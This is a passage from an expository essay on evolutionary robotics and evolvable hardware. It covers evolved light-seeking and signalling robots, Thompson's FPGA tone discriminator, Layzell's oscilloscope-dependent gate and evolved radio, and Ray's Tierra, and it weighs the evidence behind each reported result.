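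Controllers that evolved during the day did not work well at night under artificial light, and vice versa. Each evaluation lasted only about three minutes, so the light hardly changed during it and robots gained nothing by coping with both conditions. Harvey and colleagues screened the gantry from daylight and planned to later vary the lighting within each evaluation.

Robots in the first random populations often turned jerkily on the spot, which puzzled the team. The motor-control software made the robot speed up and slow down gradually when it moved across the floor, as a heavy robot would, but not when it turned, because only the lightweight mirror had to rotate. A robot with real wheels would not have moved like this. The gantry used real light and a real camera, but software still simulated part of its physics, and that part could be wrong, as in any simulator.

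### Looping and reversing towards a lamp

One robot can test only one controller at a time. Maja Mataric and Dave Cliff had shown how slow this could be with a deliberately exaggerated example in which 100 generations on a physical robot would take about five years. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) proposed speeding up such experiments by running many robots at once, with no central computer to choose the parents. They built eight robots, each 12 cm across, from plastic food containers, Lego motors and small circuit boards. Steel strips on the floor supplied power.

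The robots were in a 130 by 200 cm pen with a lamp in the middle. Whenever a robot reached the lamp, it gained "energy" (a number in its memory), and a built-in routine moved it back to the edge. Each robot broadcast single weights from its network, sometimes with a small mutation, to any robot within a few centimetres. Robots with more energy broadcast more often and were less likely to accept weights from others. As a result, the weights of robots that often reached the lamp spread through the group.

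The network was tiny. Its only sensor input was 1 if the left light sensor was brighter than the right one, and 0 otherwise. Each wheel had a basic speed, b, and a change, w, that applied only when the input was 1:

- **Right side brighter:** left wheel b₁, right wheel b₂.
- **Left side brighter:** left wheel b₁ + w₁, right wheel b₂ + w₂.

A controller could therefore make only two movements, and the sensors switched the robot between them. Watson and colleagues designed one by hand that made the robot curve towards whichever side was brighter. The robot weaved towards the lamp by a fairly direct route.

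Evolution often produced a different solution: the robot always turned the same way but varied how tightly it turned. For example, a robot might turn sharply left while the lamp is on its left. Once it has turned past the lamp, the right sensor receives more light, the curve widens, and the robot heads roughly toward the lamp. Other evolved robots corrected their heading by backing up in a short arc, and a few approached the lamp entirely in reverse. These solutions were valid because the task was to reach the lamp and did not require the robot to face forward.

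Watson and colleagues compared six runs of evolution with six runs of the hand-designed controller, each lasting 140 minutes. The evolved robots began with all weights at zero, so their networks could not move them at first, but within 20 minutes the group was reaching the lamp about four times a minute. It eventually overtook the hand-designed group. Watson and colleagues report that evolution outperformed the design "with probability p = 0.935" on a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two sets of results by rank. This test does not give the probability that one method is better. If the figure is one minus the usual p-value, the p-value is 0.065, just above the customary 0.05 threshold for significance. The runs are good evidence that evolution could match a competent design, but weaker evidence that it did better.

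### Why looping may have worked better

In 2002, Watson and colleagues offered several possible reasons why looping succeeded. The robots read their light sensors infrequently, so a fast robot with the hand-designed controller often travelled too far before it corrected its course. The team had to run that controller below top speed, whereas looping robots could drive faster. Looping might also cope better with walls, other robots and small hardware differences between robots. Or it might be easier for evolution to find, because more settings of the weights produce it. Watson and colleagues called these explanations hypotheses and listed them among the questions for future work.

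The 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues, which Watson co-authored, is more definite. It reports that analysis had shown looping to occupy an extremely large part of the search space, and that looping was more robust to hardware differences and less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner. It gives no measurements to support these claims. Watson may have done further work between the two texts, but readers can check only the hypotheses.

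The claim about the search space is easy to check because each of the four weights was a whole number from −8 to 7, which gives 16⁴, or 65,536, possible networks. A robot turns towards its slower wheel. If the motors follow the weights exactly, about 70% of the networks turn the robot in the same direction whichever sensor receives more light. About 10% always turn it towards the brighter side, as the hand-designed controller did. Another 10% always turn it away, and the rest drive straight in at least one case.

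This count supports the idea that looping was easier to find, although many of the 70% would never reach the lamp. Some spin on the spot, and others keep turning in the same circle. The count also doesn't explain why looping robots might reach the lamp more often. To find out, an experimenter could run both kinds of controller at the same motor speed, then alone in the pen, and then with a faster sensor.

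### Signals, false signals and hiding

A team in Lausanne studied robots that had to take account of one another's behaviour, unlike the light-seeking robots, which exchanged weights but did not need to. Each robot had two wheels and a blue light that it could switch on and off. The robots scored by finding food and avoiding poison. Both were large red lights that looked the same from a distance, so a robot could help others by marking the food with its blue light.

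In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) varied how closely related the robots in a group were and whether selection acted on groups or individuals. Useful communication evolved readily when group members were genetically similar and when selection acted on groups. When selection acted on individuals in groups of unrelated robots, deceptive signals evolved and the groups performed worse. According to Lehman and colleagues, some robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, and their competitors then evolved to light up near the poison.

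A made-up example shows why the level of selection matters. Suppose ten robots score 10 points each, for a total of 100. One of them then lures the other nine to the poison, which halves their scores and reduces the total to 55. If the program copies the best groups, the deceiver's genotype disappears along with its group, but if it copies the best individuals, the deceiver gets more copies than before because it still has 10 points while its rivals have 5. A designer who wanted an efficient group but selected the best individuals would have chosen the wrong criterion, even if the points for food and poison were right.

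Relatedness has a similar effect. A robot that leads another to food helps a copy of its own genotype if the two are genetically identical, but may only help a rival to be copied if they are unrelated.

Floreano and colleagues also found that groups evolved several signalling systems, some more efficient than others, and that an established system could keep a better one from evolving. Suppose all the robots emit blue light near poison and avoid it when they see it. A mutant that emits blue light near food will drive its companions away from the food, even if that convention would work better for the whole group. The signal and the response have to change together, which small random mutations rarely achieve.

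The statistical comparison came from simulations, although the project also used real robots. Each condition had 20 runs, each with 100 groups of ten robots, or 1,000 robots per generation. For each run, Floreano and colleagues averaged the groups' performance over the last 50 generations, then compared the 20 averages from each condition. This evidence is much stronger than that from the few runs of the gantry robot or the light-seeking robots. It shows that deception depended on the conditions of selection and was not just something that happened in one run.

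The best-known story from this project is less well supported. In experiments that favoured competition, the team expected robots to keep their lights off near food. Lehman and colleagues report that some robots still lit up at the food but drove behind it, which hid their light from the others. Their source for this detail is a personal communication from a member of the team, not a published measurement.

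The story is plausible, but a robot could also end up behind the food for another reason, such as a crowd in front of it. To tell the difference, an experimenter would have to record whether robots stood on the side away from their competitors more often than expected by chance. The 2007 study measured how often robots signalled near food and near poison, so a robot that lit up behind the food would count as an honest signaller.

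### Wear and physical danger

Khepera withstood its collisions well, and the only repairs Floreano and Mondada mention during the ten-day charger experiment are new bulbs for the lamp tower. Watson and colleagues had more trouble, and write that research robots, including their own, need almost constant attention to keep working. Using eight robots spread the wear and let the experiment continue if one broke down.

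These machines were poor tests of whether an evolved controller could hurt somebody. Khepera was tiny, with a top speed of about 8 centimetres per second. On a large robot arm or a vehicle, even the random controllers of a first generation could do serious damage.

An engineer can limit that danger with safeguards that evolution cannot alter. The gantry's software kept the robot from pushing further into a wall after a collision and made it accelerate gradually, whatever speed the network output. Watson and colleagues gave their robots a separate routine that turned them by a random amount when they seemed to be stuck. On a heavier machine, limits on speed and force would also have to be outside the part of the controller that evolves.

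## Circuits evolved on physical chips

The Sussex gantry robot's controllers were neural networks that ran as software on an ordinary computer. Adrian Thompson, a doctoral student at the same university, wanted to evolve the electronics itself. He used intrinsic hardware evolution, in which a computer sets up each candidate circuit on a physical device and scores how the device behaves. In extrinsic evolution, the experimenter tests candidates in simulation and puts only the winner into hardware. Thompson began with a robot, and the same research led to his best-known circuit, which distinguishes two tones.

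### Why the Sussex group dropped the rules of circuit design

A chip has too many transistors for an engineer to work out how each one affects all the others, so engineers divide a circuit into modules that affect one another only through a few known connections. They usually add a clock, a regular electrical pulse that sets when each part passes on its result. By then each voltage has settled at a clear 0 or 1, so engineers can ignore how it got there.

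In *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* (1995), Thompson argued that evolution can do without these rules because the algorithm scores only what the whole circuit does. Effects that engineers suppress, such as interference between wires and brief false signals, might then become useful. He also thought that evolution might find something better suited to silicon than a neural network. Biological neural networks have slow units with many connections, whereas a chip has very fast units but little room for wiring because it is flat.

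Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, made the same case and described the drawbacks, chiefly the large number of trials required. Simulation may not save time, because a model of detailed semiconductor physics, if one can be built, can take as long to run as a test of the real circuit.

Thompson also foresaw the problem his later circuit became known for. No two chips are exactly alike, so a circuit might come to depend on tiny delays in the chip it evolved on. He suggested varying the temperature or supply voltage during evolution, testing each candidate on several chips, or evolving the circuit a little further each time it was moved to another chip.

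Thompson had already seen this dependence in a simulation. Each simulated network had 100 logic gates, each with a fixed random delay of 1 to 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and the task was to produce 1,000 cycles per second without a clock. The best network ran at 18 million cycles per second in the first generation and at about 4,000 after 40 generations. The later network combined rapid trains of pulses at slightly different frequencies, which produced a slow beat, much as two nearly identical musical notes do. When Thompson changed the gates' delays, it behaved much like the networks of the first generation.

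### A robot controlled by 32 bits of memory

Thompson's robot, Mr Chips, was 46 cm across and 63 cm high, with two wheels and two sonar sensors pointing left and right. Its task was to keep moving in the middle of an empty 2.9 by 4.2 metre arena. A conventional controller would have a timer for each sonar to measure the echo's delay, a central unit to choose the wheel speeds, and further circuits to turn those speeds into pulses for the motors.

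Thompson left out all of these except a small memory chip. The sonar signals went straight into the chip, and two of its outputs drove the motors. For each combination of two sonar signals and two stored bits, the memory held the next values of the two stored bits. There are 16 such combinations, each needing two bits, so the memory needed 32 bits. The genotype specified these bits, the speed of a clock, and whether each signal had to wait for the clock or could change at any moment.

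The direct connection made the task harder. Each sonar pulse lasted only as long as the echo took to return, about 9 milliseconds for a wall 1.5 metres away, and the sonars fired only once every 200 milliseconds. Such short pulses could not turn the motors with enough force, so the circuit had to lengthen them.

The fitness function added two terms, one for each dimension of the room, each falling from 1 at the centre to 0.1 at a wall. It subtracted 1 whenever the robot was stationary. A robot therefore scored up to 2 for moving at the centre, 1 for standing still there, and 0.2 for moving in a corner. Each candidate had four trials, and only the worst one counted.

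For convenience, Thompson evolved the controllers with the robot's wheels spinning in the air. A computer measured the wheel speeds, calculated where the robot would have gone in a simulated room, and sent the circuit artificial echoes to match. After 35 generations the robot also avoided the walls of the real arena, although noise made it take a different path each time it started from the same place.

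One of the evolved controllers used a clock of 9 cycles per second, about twice the rate of the sonar. Only one of its two stored bits waited for the clock. Thompson could diagram all the controller's states, but he thought nobody could easily have predicted the robot's behaviour from the diagram, because so much depended on the timing of the echoes. In later experiments, Paul Layzell (1998) reports in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, evolution failed when every signal had to wait for the clock. This supports Thompson's argument that the usual rules can exclude good solutions, at least for a circuit this small. According to Thompson and colleagues, the controller also still worked if any single bit of its memory was stuck at 0 or 1.

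### A circuit that distinguishes two tones

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) described the first circuit evolved directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose wiring depends on the contents of a memory. A computer can turn the chip into a different circuit by writing new bits to that memory. Thompson used a test version of the Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 rows of 64 cells. Each cell can perform a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours and can pass other signals straight through. No memory setting can damage the chip, so the evolutionary algorithm could safely try any of them.

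Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner of the chip. Eighteen bits set each cell's operation and connections, so the genotype had 1,800 bits and could encode about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1 kHz (1,000 cycles per second) from one of 10 kHz, both square waves, which switch abruptly between high and low. It had to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

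The circuit had no clock or external timing component, either of which would have made the task trivial. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a signal that passed once through all 100 cells would take at most half a microsecond. The high part of the wave lasts 50 microseconds at 10 kHz and 500 microseconds at 1 kHz. Many people who heard about the plan thought it could not work.

Each candidate heard ten bursts of half a second, five of each tone, in random order. During each burst, a device called an integrator added up the output voltage over time. Apart from a constant scale factor, the fitness was

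|k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counted, so it did not matter which tone gave the high output. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but Thompson needed them to correct a measuring error. A circuit that only connects its input to its output should score nothing, because a square wave is high half the time at either frequency. But the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two frequencies, so without the correction a plain wire earned a score and the search could not get beyond it. Earlier attempts had also failed because their scoring depended only on whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, which gave no credit for small improvements.

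The population was 50. The best circuit passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 were offspring with an average of 2.7 mutations each. The best circuit changed as follows:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still roughly a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz only |
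| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with very irregular waves |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid false pulses |
| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible fault |

Thompson continued the run to about generation 5,000 but saw no further change. At five seconds per candidate, testing 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations takes about two weeks, which is consistent with his figure of two to three weeks for the whole experiment.

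The irregular waves of the middle generations showed that the cells were not working as logic gates. A logic gate is a strong amplifier made of a few transistors. In a normal digital circuit, its output quickly reaches one of two extreme voltages, which engineers treat as 0 and 1. Thompson's circuits contained loops that violated the usual design rules, so the gates could also produce voltages in between.

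### Cells with no path to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first removed every cell and wire with no path to the output. About half remained. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the circuit performed as well as before, the program left the cell fixed and went on to another. Some cells in one corner had so little effect that the program missed it, so Thompson checked those by watching voltages on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

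Thirty-two cells could not be fixed without harming the circuit's performance. Some of them had no path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of these usually had a small effect, such as a false pulse or a short delay when the tone changed. But fixing one cell, whose own output was not connected to anything, severely disrupted the circuit. Two working connections also passed through this cell, but Thompson left them in place and fixed only the cell's logical operation.

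Thompson concluded that these cells must affect their neighbours by some route other than the normal wires. He suggested the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one conductor disturbs another nearby. He called these "possible mechanisms", since the fixing test shows that the cells had an effect but not how they produced it.

This result fits the strict sense of surprise that Ronald and colleagues proposed. Thompson knew every bit of the design but still could not derive the behaviour from it. However, he had expected evolution to use physical effects that designers avoid, and had set up the experiment to allow this.

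### A warmer chip and a different corner

During evolution the chip's case was at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. At 31°C it had a good deal of room for error, since it gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening. Both changes shifted the dividing line between the tones. The circuit still worked, but when hot its output occasionally dropped briefly to 0 volts during the 10 kHz tone, and when cold it occasionally rose briefly to 5 volts during the 1 kHz tone. Some sensitivity was to be expected, because the circuit could measure time only by the speed of its own components, which depends on temperature.

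Thompson next loaded the final population into a completely different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the old position lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness in the new position, and after 100 more generations a circuit performed perfectly there. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original corner, the best circuit again did worse, but another performed perfectly.

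These results show a smaller loss of performance than some later summaries suggest. Layzell wrote in 1998 that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or another area of the same chip. Thompson's 1996 figures show a small loss in another area, and in 1999 Layzell and Thompson wrote only that the circuit performed worse on another chip. A 7% loss would still matter to anyone who wanted to manufacture the circuit, but the population contained most of what was needed to recover it.

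Layzell found similar fault tolerance in a population of his own. He had evolved a circuit that used eight transistors and failed when he removed any one of them. But whichever transistor he removed, at least one of the 50 circuits in the final population still scored above 75% of the maximum. He suggested that a manufacturer might load a population of circuits into each device instead of a single circuit.

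### What the 1999 analysis explained

In 1999, Thompson and Layzell published a closer study of the tone circuit. They drew the working cells as an ordinary logic diagram with three parts. The first two contain loops, but whenever the input is high, certain gates stop responding to their other inputs, which breaks the loops. Both parts stop changing within 20 nanoseconds. The third part is a loop that holds the output steady.

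The output changed only at the end of a high pulse. Even for a single pulse, it settled at the right level within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. This was very hard to explain because the circuit seemed to be completely inactive during the pulse, yet its output afterwards depended on how long the pulse had lasted.

They tested for hidden activity in several ways. Power consumption during the pulse fell to its resting level. They routed signals from each of the loops to the chip's pins and found no activity. A detector built from two spare cells to catch very short pulses found none either. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips could distinguish the tones. The effect therefore depended on something in the original type of chip that is not in the logic diagram.

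A further clue came from an early ancestor, the first circuit in the run to respond to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. In the final circuit, the first part starts to oscillate similarly after each pulse. The first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation differ with the pulse's length, and the other two parts turn the difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this conversion well enough to reproduce it in simulation.

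The delays on the connections between the parts were critical, and the cells without a path to the output all lay on or beside these connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as holding those cells fixed. This explains the cells' influence much better than the 1996 study could, but it does not identify how they physically altered the delays.

Thompson and Layzell could not determine what recorded the length of the pulse, though they ruled out circulating pulses, beats between fast oscillations, and the warming of the chip by its own current. They guessed that a parasitic capacitance, an unintended ability of some part of the chip to store charge, charged or discharged slowly during the pulse. They also found that the high half of each input cycle returned the circuit to the same logical state, which made it unlikely to run well for weeks and then suddenly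 fail.

### Evolving on several chips at once

Thompson planned to deal with heat and differences between chips by testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, each at its own temperature and with a range of supply voltages. The chips would work in parallel, so the tests would take no longer. He thought it should be possible to make a general solution easier to find than a specialised one, but said success was not certain.

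If fitness is the average of the ten scores, a circuit that works perfectly on nine chips and not at all on the tenth scores 90%, and may stay ahead of one that does fairly well on all ten. If fitness is the worst score, as it was for the sonar robot, the first circuit scores zero.

According to *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021), Thompson went on to build such a test environment, which he called the Evolvatron. Layzell regarded testing on several chips as the only practical way to evolve circuits that worked over a wide range of temperatures, because a single chip would have to heat up and cool down several times during each short trial. But he also worried that the method would exclude useful effects before anybody had discovered them. In a later Sussex project, robots used vision circuits evolved on an array of transistors, and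 the researchers evolved some circuits that worked in several areas of the array. This supports Thompson's hope, but only for differences within one device.

### A transistor circuit completed by an oscilloscope

The inside of an FPGA is hard to measure, so Layzell built a larger device on which he could reach every connection. His evolvable motherboard is a grid of wires with about 1,500 electronic switches, and an experimenter plugs transistors or other components into the grid. The genotype determines which switches are on, and a computer can set them all in less than a millisecond. The switches also behave like small resistors, so they are part of the circuit as well as connecting its components.

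Layzell first evolved a NOT gate, which gives a high output for a low input and a low output for a high one. The algorithm could use two transistors, a positive supply and a connection to 0 volts. He tested each candidate with 50 high and 50 low inputs in random order and subtracted one set of output voltages from the other. After about 2,000 generations with almost no progress, a working circuit appeared, and it was nearly perfect within about 50 more generations.

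The circuit did not use the 0-volt connection, so it should not have worked. Layzell found that current was reaching 0 volts through the oscilloscope he was using to watch the output, which had a resistance of 10 million ohms. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the circuit stopped working.

The evidence for this explanation is unusually good. Layzell not only unplugged the oscilloscope but also swapped the transistors for others of the same type. The swap gave almost the same score, which ruled out a quirk of the original pair. The circuit also worked in a simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. The circuit did produce the correct output it was scored on, but only while the measuring equipment remained connected. An experimenter could have prevented the problem by disconnecting the oscilloscope during the scored tests, or by unplugging it at random.

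### The evolved radio

Layzell then tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave without any input. Designers normally get the timing from a capacitor, a component that stores charge, but large capacitors are difficult to fit on a chip. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes his attempt to do without one. He gave the algorithm ten transistors on the evolvable motherboard and a target frequency of 25 kHz.

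In preliminary runs he rewarded only the frequency and size of an oscillation, and evolution got nowhere. A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so there was nothing for selection to improve. Layzell therefore also rewarded the amplitude of the output, meaning the size of its swings, even when the signal was only noise. The fitness function was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

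Here a is the amplitude and f the average frequency over 20 samples, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest sampled frequencies, and k is a constant. The ratio f_min / f_max rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when f is 25 kHz. If the frequency was 60 Hz or lower, only the amplitude counted. Layzell chose this limit so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply could not be mistaken for an oscillation.

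Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators, which came within 1% of the target frequency and had an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored highly, but on the oscilloscope they showed only a weak signal of about 10 to 50 millivolts, with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory.

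The test missed the fluctuations because it was so short. The 20 samples came 100 microseconds apart, so the test lasted 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz. Suppose a signal stays at 25 kHz for 5 milliseconds and then jumps to 15 kHz. If all 20 samples fall before the jump, the ratio is 1 and the last bracket is 25,000, so the circuit gets full marks for frequency. If the jump comes halfway through the samples, the ratio is 0.6, the average is 20 kHz and the bracket is 20,000, which gives a product of 12,000, less than half as much. A circuit could therefore score very well with a signal that a person watching for a full second would judge useless.

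Such circuits arose because the reward for amplitude favoured amplifiers from the start, whether or not they oscillated, and an amplifier with a suitable aerial can pick up a signal already in the air. Layzell expected interference from the mains and set the mains limit to guard against it, but he did not guard against other outside signals. His measure checked for a 25 kHz signal at the output without checking that the circuit had generated it.

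The circuits used the motherboard's printed metal tracks as an aerial. The tracks were connected to an open switch, which has a resistance of at least 100 million ohms and so hardly drains even a very weak signal. The evidence for the aerial is direct. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when a person brought a hand close and fell again if the person was earthed. The evidence that the signals came from the computers is weaker. Bird and Layzell state it as a fact but do not report shielding the circuit or moving it to another room, either of which would have tested it. They also do not say how many of the ten unsuccessful runs produced radios.

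Replacing the transistors in the true oscillators with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance Layzell expected did not oscillate at all. Some circuits stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains. They did not depend on the iron, because when Layzell loaded such a circuit again, it ran whether the iron was on or off. The disconnection had presumably sent a tiny disturbance through the power supply that stopped the oscillation. The same circuit did not start when its switches were set in a different order, so it probably relied on a charge left behind by one particular sequence.

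### Whether a simulation could have produced a radio

Bird and Layzell were more interested in the sensor the circuit had acquired than in the loophole. They knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sensor it was not built with. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask passed current through a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where threads of iron grew between electrodes. He rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current, which let the threads grow further. In about half a day they formed a structure that could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, although Pask had not built anything to detect sound.

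Bird and Layzell argue that evolution in simulation cannot, for practical purposes, do the same, because the programmer has to decide in advance what can affect the sensors. A simulation of the oscillator experiment would have included radio waves only if someone had programmed them in. The argument is convincing for the radio, but less so as a general claim that simulations contain only the interactions their programmers planned, since Sims's creatures drew energy from errors in the simulation. Still, a simulated creature can exploit only the program, not the physical surroundings that a real circuit can respond to.

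The same freedom makes these circuits unreliable. In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), Bird, Layzell and colleagues accept that tighter constraints would make evolved circuits more robust, but expect that they would also rule out new kinds of sensor. An engineer who wants an oscillator will gladly accept that loss, but the choice is less obvious for the use Bird and colleagues had in mind, an art installation meant to do something unforeseen.

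### After the chip went out of production

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series not long after Thompson's experiment. Unusually, the company had published what each configuration bit in the series did. Manufacturers of later FPGAs kept this secret and often encrypted it, for reasons of cost and security, so researchers could no longer evolve the bits directly. Whitley and colleagues blame this for the halt in work like Thompson's, but note that other writers blame the long tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Both explanations may be right, since a new chip alone would not have shortened the tests or made complex circuits easier to evolve. Some researchers turned to transistor arrays or to more abstract circuits that run on top of an ordinary FPGA.

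In 2015, programmers worked out and published the configuration format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley and colleagues used it to evolve circuits without a clock on 96 of the chip's blocks. They first loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model and measured frequencies between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz, a difference of about 6%.

They then evolved an oscillator. The test counted how many times the output rose past 2 volts in one second, and the best circuit reached the target count. But on the oscilloscope, its output was a high voltage with dips at irregular intervals, and its frequency was off by as much as 100 Hz at times. As with the radio, the test did not fully capture what an oscillator should do, because a count over one second does not measure the spacing between pulses.

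This oscillator depended on its chip much more than Thompson's tone circuit depended on its corner. It produced nothing on two other chips, and on a third it ran at a different frequency, about 30 kHz. When Whitley and colleagues heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose sharply and then the output fell to zero, but it recovered once the chip cooled. They tested only one evolved circuit this way, so the result does not show how often such circuits fail.

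Researchers have since repeated the tone experiment on an iCE40. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) presents a new evolved tone discriminator, for which they mapped the structure of the old Xilinx chip onto the new one. Software such as *CoBEA*, a framework for evolving FPGA configurations directly, saves researchers some of the work of starting from scratch.

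The 2022 set-up can reconfigure the chip over 130 times as often as earlier approaches. Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds to load each candidate, and at that rate the 250,000 candidates of a run like Thompson's would take ten days to load. Faster loading does not shorten the tests themselves, however. Thompson tested each candidate with five seconds of tones, which adds up to two weeks over the whole run. Thompson did not know whether evolution would have succeeded with shorter tests, and Layzell's radios show what can go wrong when a test is too short.

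## Self-replicating programs that evolve without a set goal

Layzell's radios scored well because his test was too short to expose them. Digital organisms are self-copying programs that compete without a fitness function, so an experimenter who evolves them has no such test to correct. The experimenter still decides how the programs share the processor and memory, and when they die. Those rules favour some kinds of program over others, whether or not the experimenter intended it.

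### Ray's virtual computer

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) presented Tierra, a system in which short programs compete for memory and processor time. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wanted a second example of evolution to compare with life on Earth. He started with a program that could already copy itself and hoped that a variety of others would descend from it.

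Ray ran the programs on a virtual computer, which is a computer imitated in software, for three reasons. First, self-copying programs that evolved in the code of a real machine might become viruses that were hard to eradicate. Second, a system written for one real machine would become obsolete along with it. Third, ordinary machine code is brittle, so almost any random change stops a program from working. Ray's language had only 32 instructions, each stored as five bits. Five bits have exactly 32 possible patterns, so flipping any bit in an instruction always produces another valid one.

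To keep the language small, Ray left out numerical addresses. In most machine code, a jump instruction names the place in memory where the program should continue. In Tierra, a short pattern follows the jump instead. The pattern is built from two kinds of instruction that do nothing, written as 0 and 1. The virtual computer searches outwards in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern and continues from there. A jump followed by 0001, for example, leads to the nearest 1110. Ray called these patterns templates and took the idea from proteins, which bind to each other where their shapes match.

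The memory held 60,000 instructions. A program could write only to its own block and to a second block reserved for its offspring, but it could read and run code anywhere. Each program had a virtual processor, and the processors took turns running. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began removing programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Mutations came from random changes in memory and from copying errors, which flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

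Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, while he was debugging the system. It was 80 instructions long, and 48 belonged to templates. It found the templates that marked its beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, and reserved a block of memory of that size. It then called its copy procedure, which copied the program one instruction at a time, and released the offspring to run on its own.

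### A program that ran its neighbour's code

A single flipped bit could produce a much shorter program. In the ancestor, the template 1100 marked the start of the copy procedure, and 1110 marked the end of the whole program. A mutation in instruction 42 changed 1100 to 1110. The mutant therefore located its end at the start of its copy procedure, calculated its length as 45 instructions, and copied only those.

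The 45-instruction offspring had no copy procedure, so it could not reproduce alone. But when it tried to call one, the search for a matching template continued into neighbouring memory, usually for 200 to 400 instructions. If an ancestor was within that distance, the short program's processor ran the ancestor's copying code and made another short program. Ray called these programs parasites, although they harmed their hosts only by competing with them. They usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

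Other types followed, each of which depended on those already there:

| Type | Length in instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own copying code |
| Parasite | 45 | With the copying code of a nearby host |
| Resistant host | 79 | With its own code; the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Parasite that overcomes this resistance | 51 | With the resistant host's copying code |
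| Hyper-parasite | 80 | With its own code, and with the processors of parasites |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Only next to a similar program |
| Cheater | 27 | By intercepting control as it passes between social programs |

Ray tested several of these relationships directly. When he put one parasite between two resistant hosts, it made a few copies and then disappeared, but when he put it with the ancestor, the two populations rose and fell in a stable cycle. Only one of the 15 parasites of length 51 that he tried against the resistant host could persist. He did not determine how the resistance worked or how that parasite got around it.

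He did explain how the hyper-parasites worked. A parasite that calls a host's copy procedure gets control back when the procedure ends. A hyper-parasite's copy procedure instead jumps to the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop, which stores the hyper-parasite's location and length in the parasite's processor. From then on, that processor copies the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of closely related programs.

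Some of their descendants became shorter by using templates of three instructions instead of four. One type jumped to a template at its end, whereas the ancestor jumped to one at its beginning. If a similar program lay just before it in memory, the jump landed at the end of that neighbour, and execution continued into the beginning of the program that had jumped. The cheaters lay between two such programs and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other.

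According to the Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

### How much Ray had built in

Lehman and colleagues report that Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but that complex ecologies arose the first time it ran without crashing. Ray told the Messenger that he had had no idea so many types would appear. The biologist Francisco Ayala was less impressed by digital evolution in general. O'Neill's *Digital Evolution* (2003) quotes him as saying that computers "can give you only what you put in".

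Ayala is right in the sense that Ray's rules made parasitism possible. They let programs run one another's code, and the search for templates could continue past a program's boundary. His paper mentions parasites and hosts among the relationships that such rules can allow or prevent. But Ray did not write a parasite, and it would have taken considerable foresight to work out that flipping one bit would produce a viable one.

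The parasite's advantage also depended on how processor time was shared. Ray made each program's share proportional to its length raised to a chosen power. The ancestor needed 813 steps for each copy after its first, or about ten steps per instruction. If the parasite also needs ten, it takes about 450 steps per copy. It then reproduces about 1.8 times as often as its host when the power is 0, because every program gets the same time. Raising the power to 1 gives the host 1.8 times as much time as the parasite, which removes the advantage.

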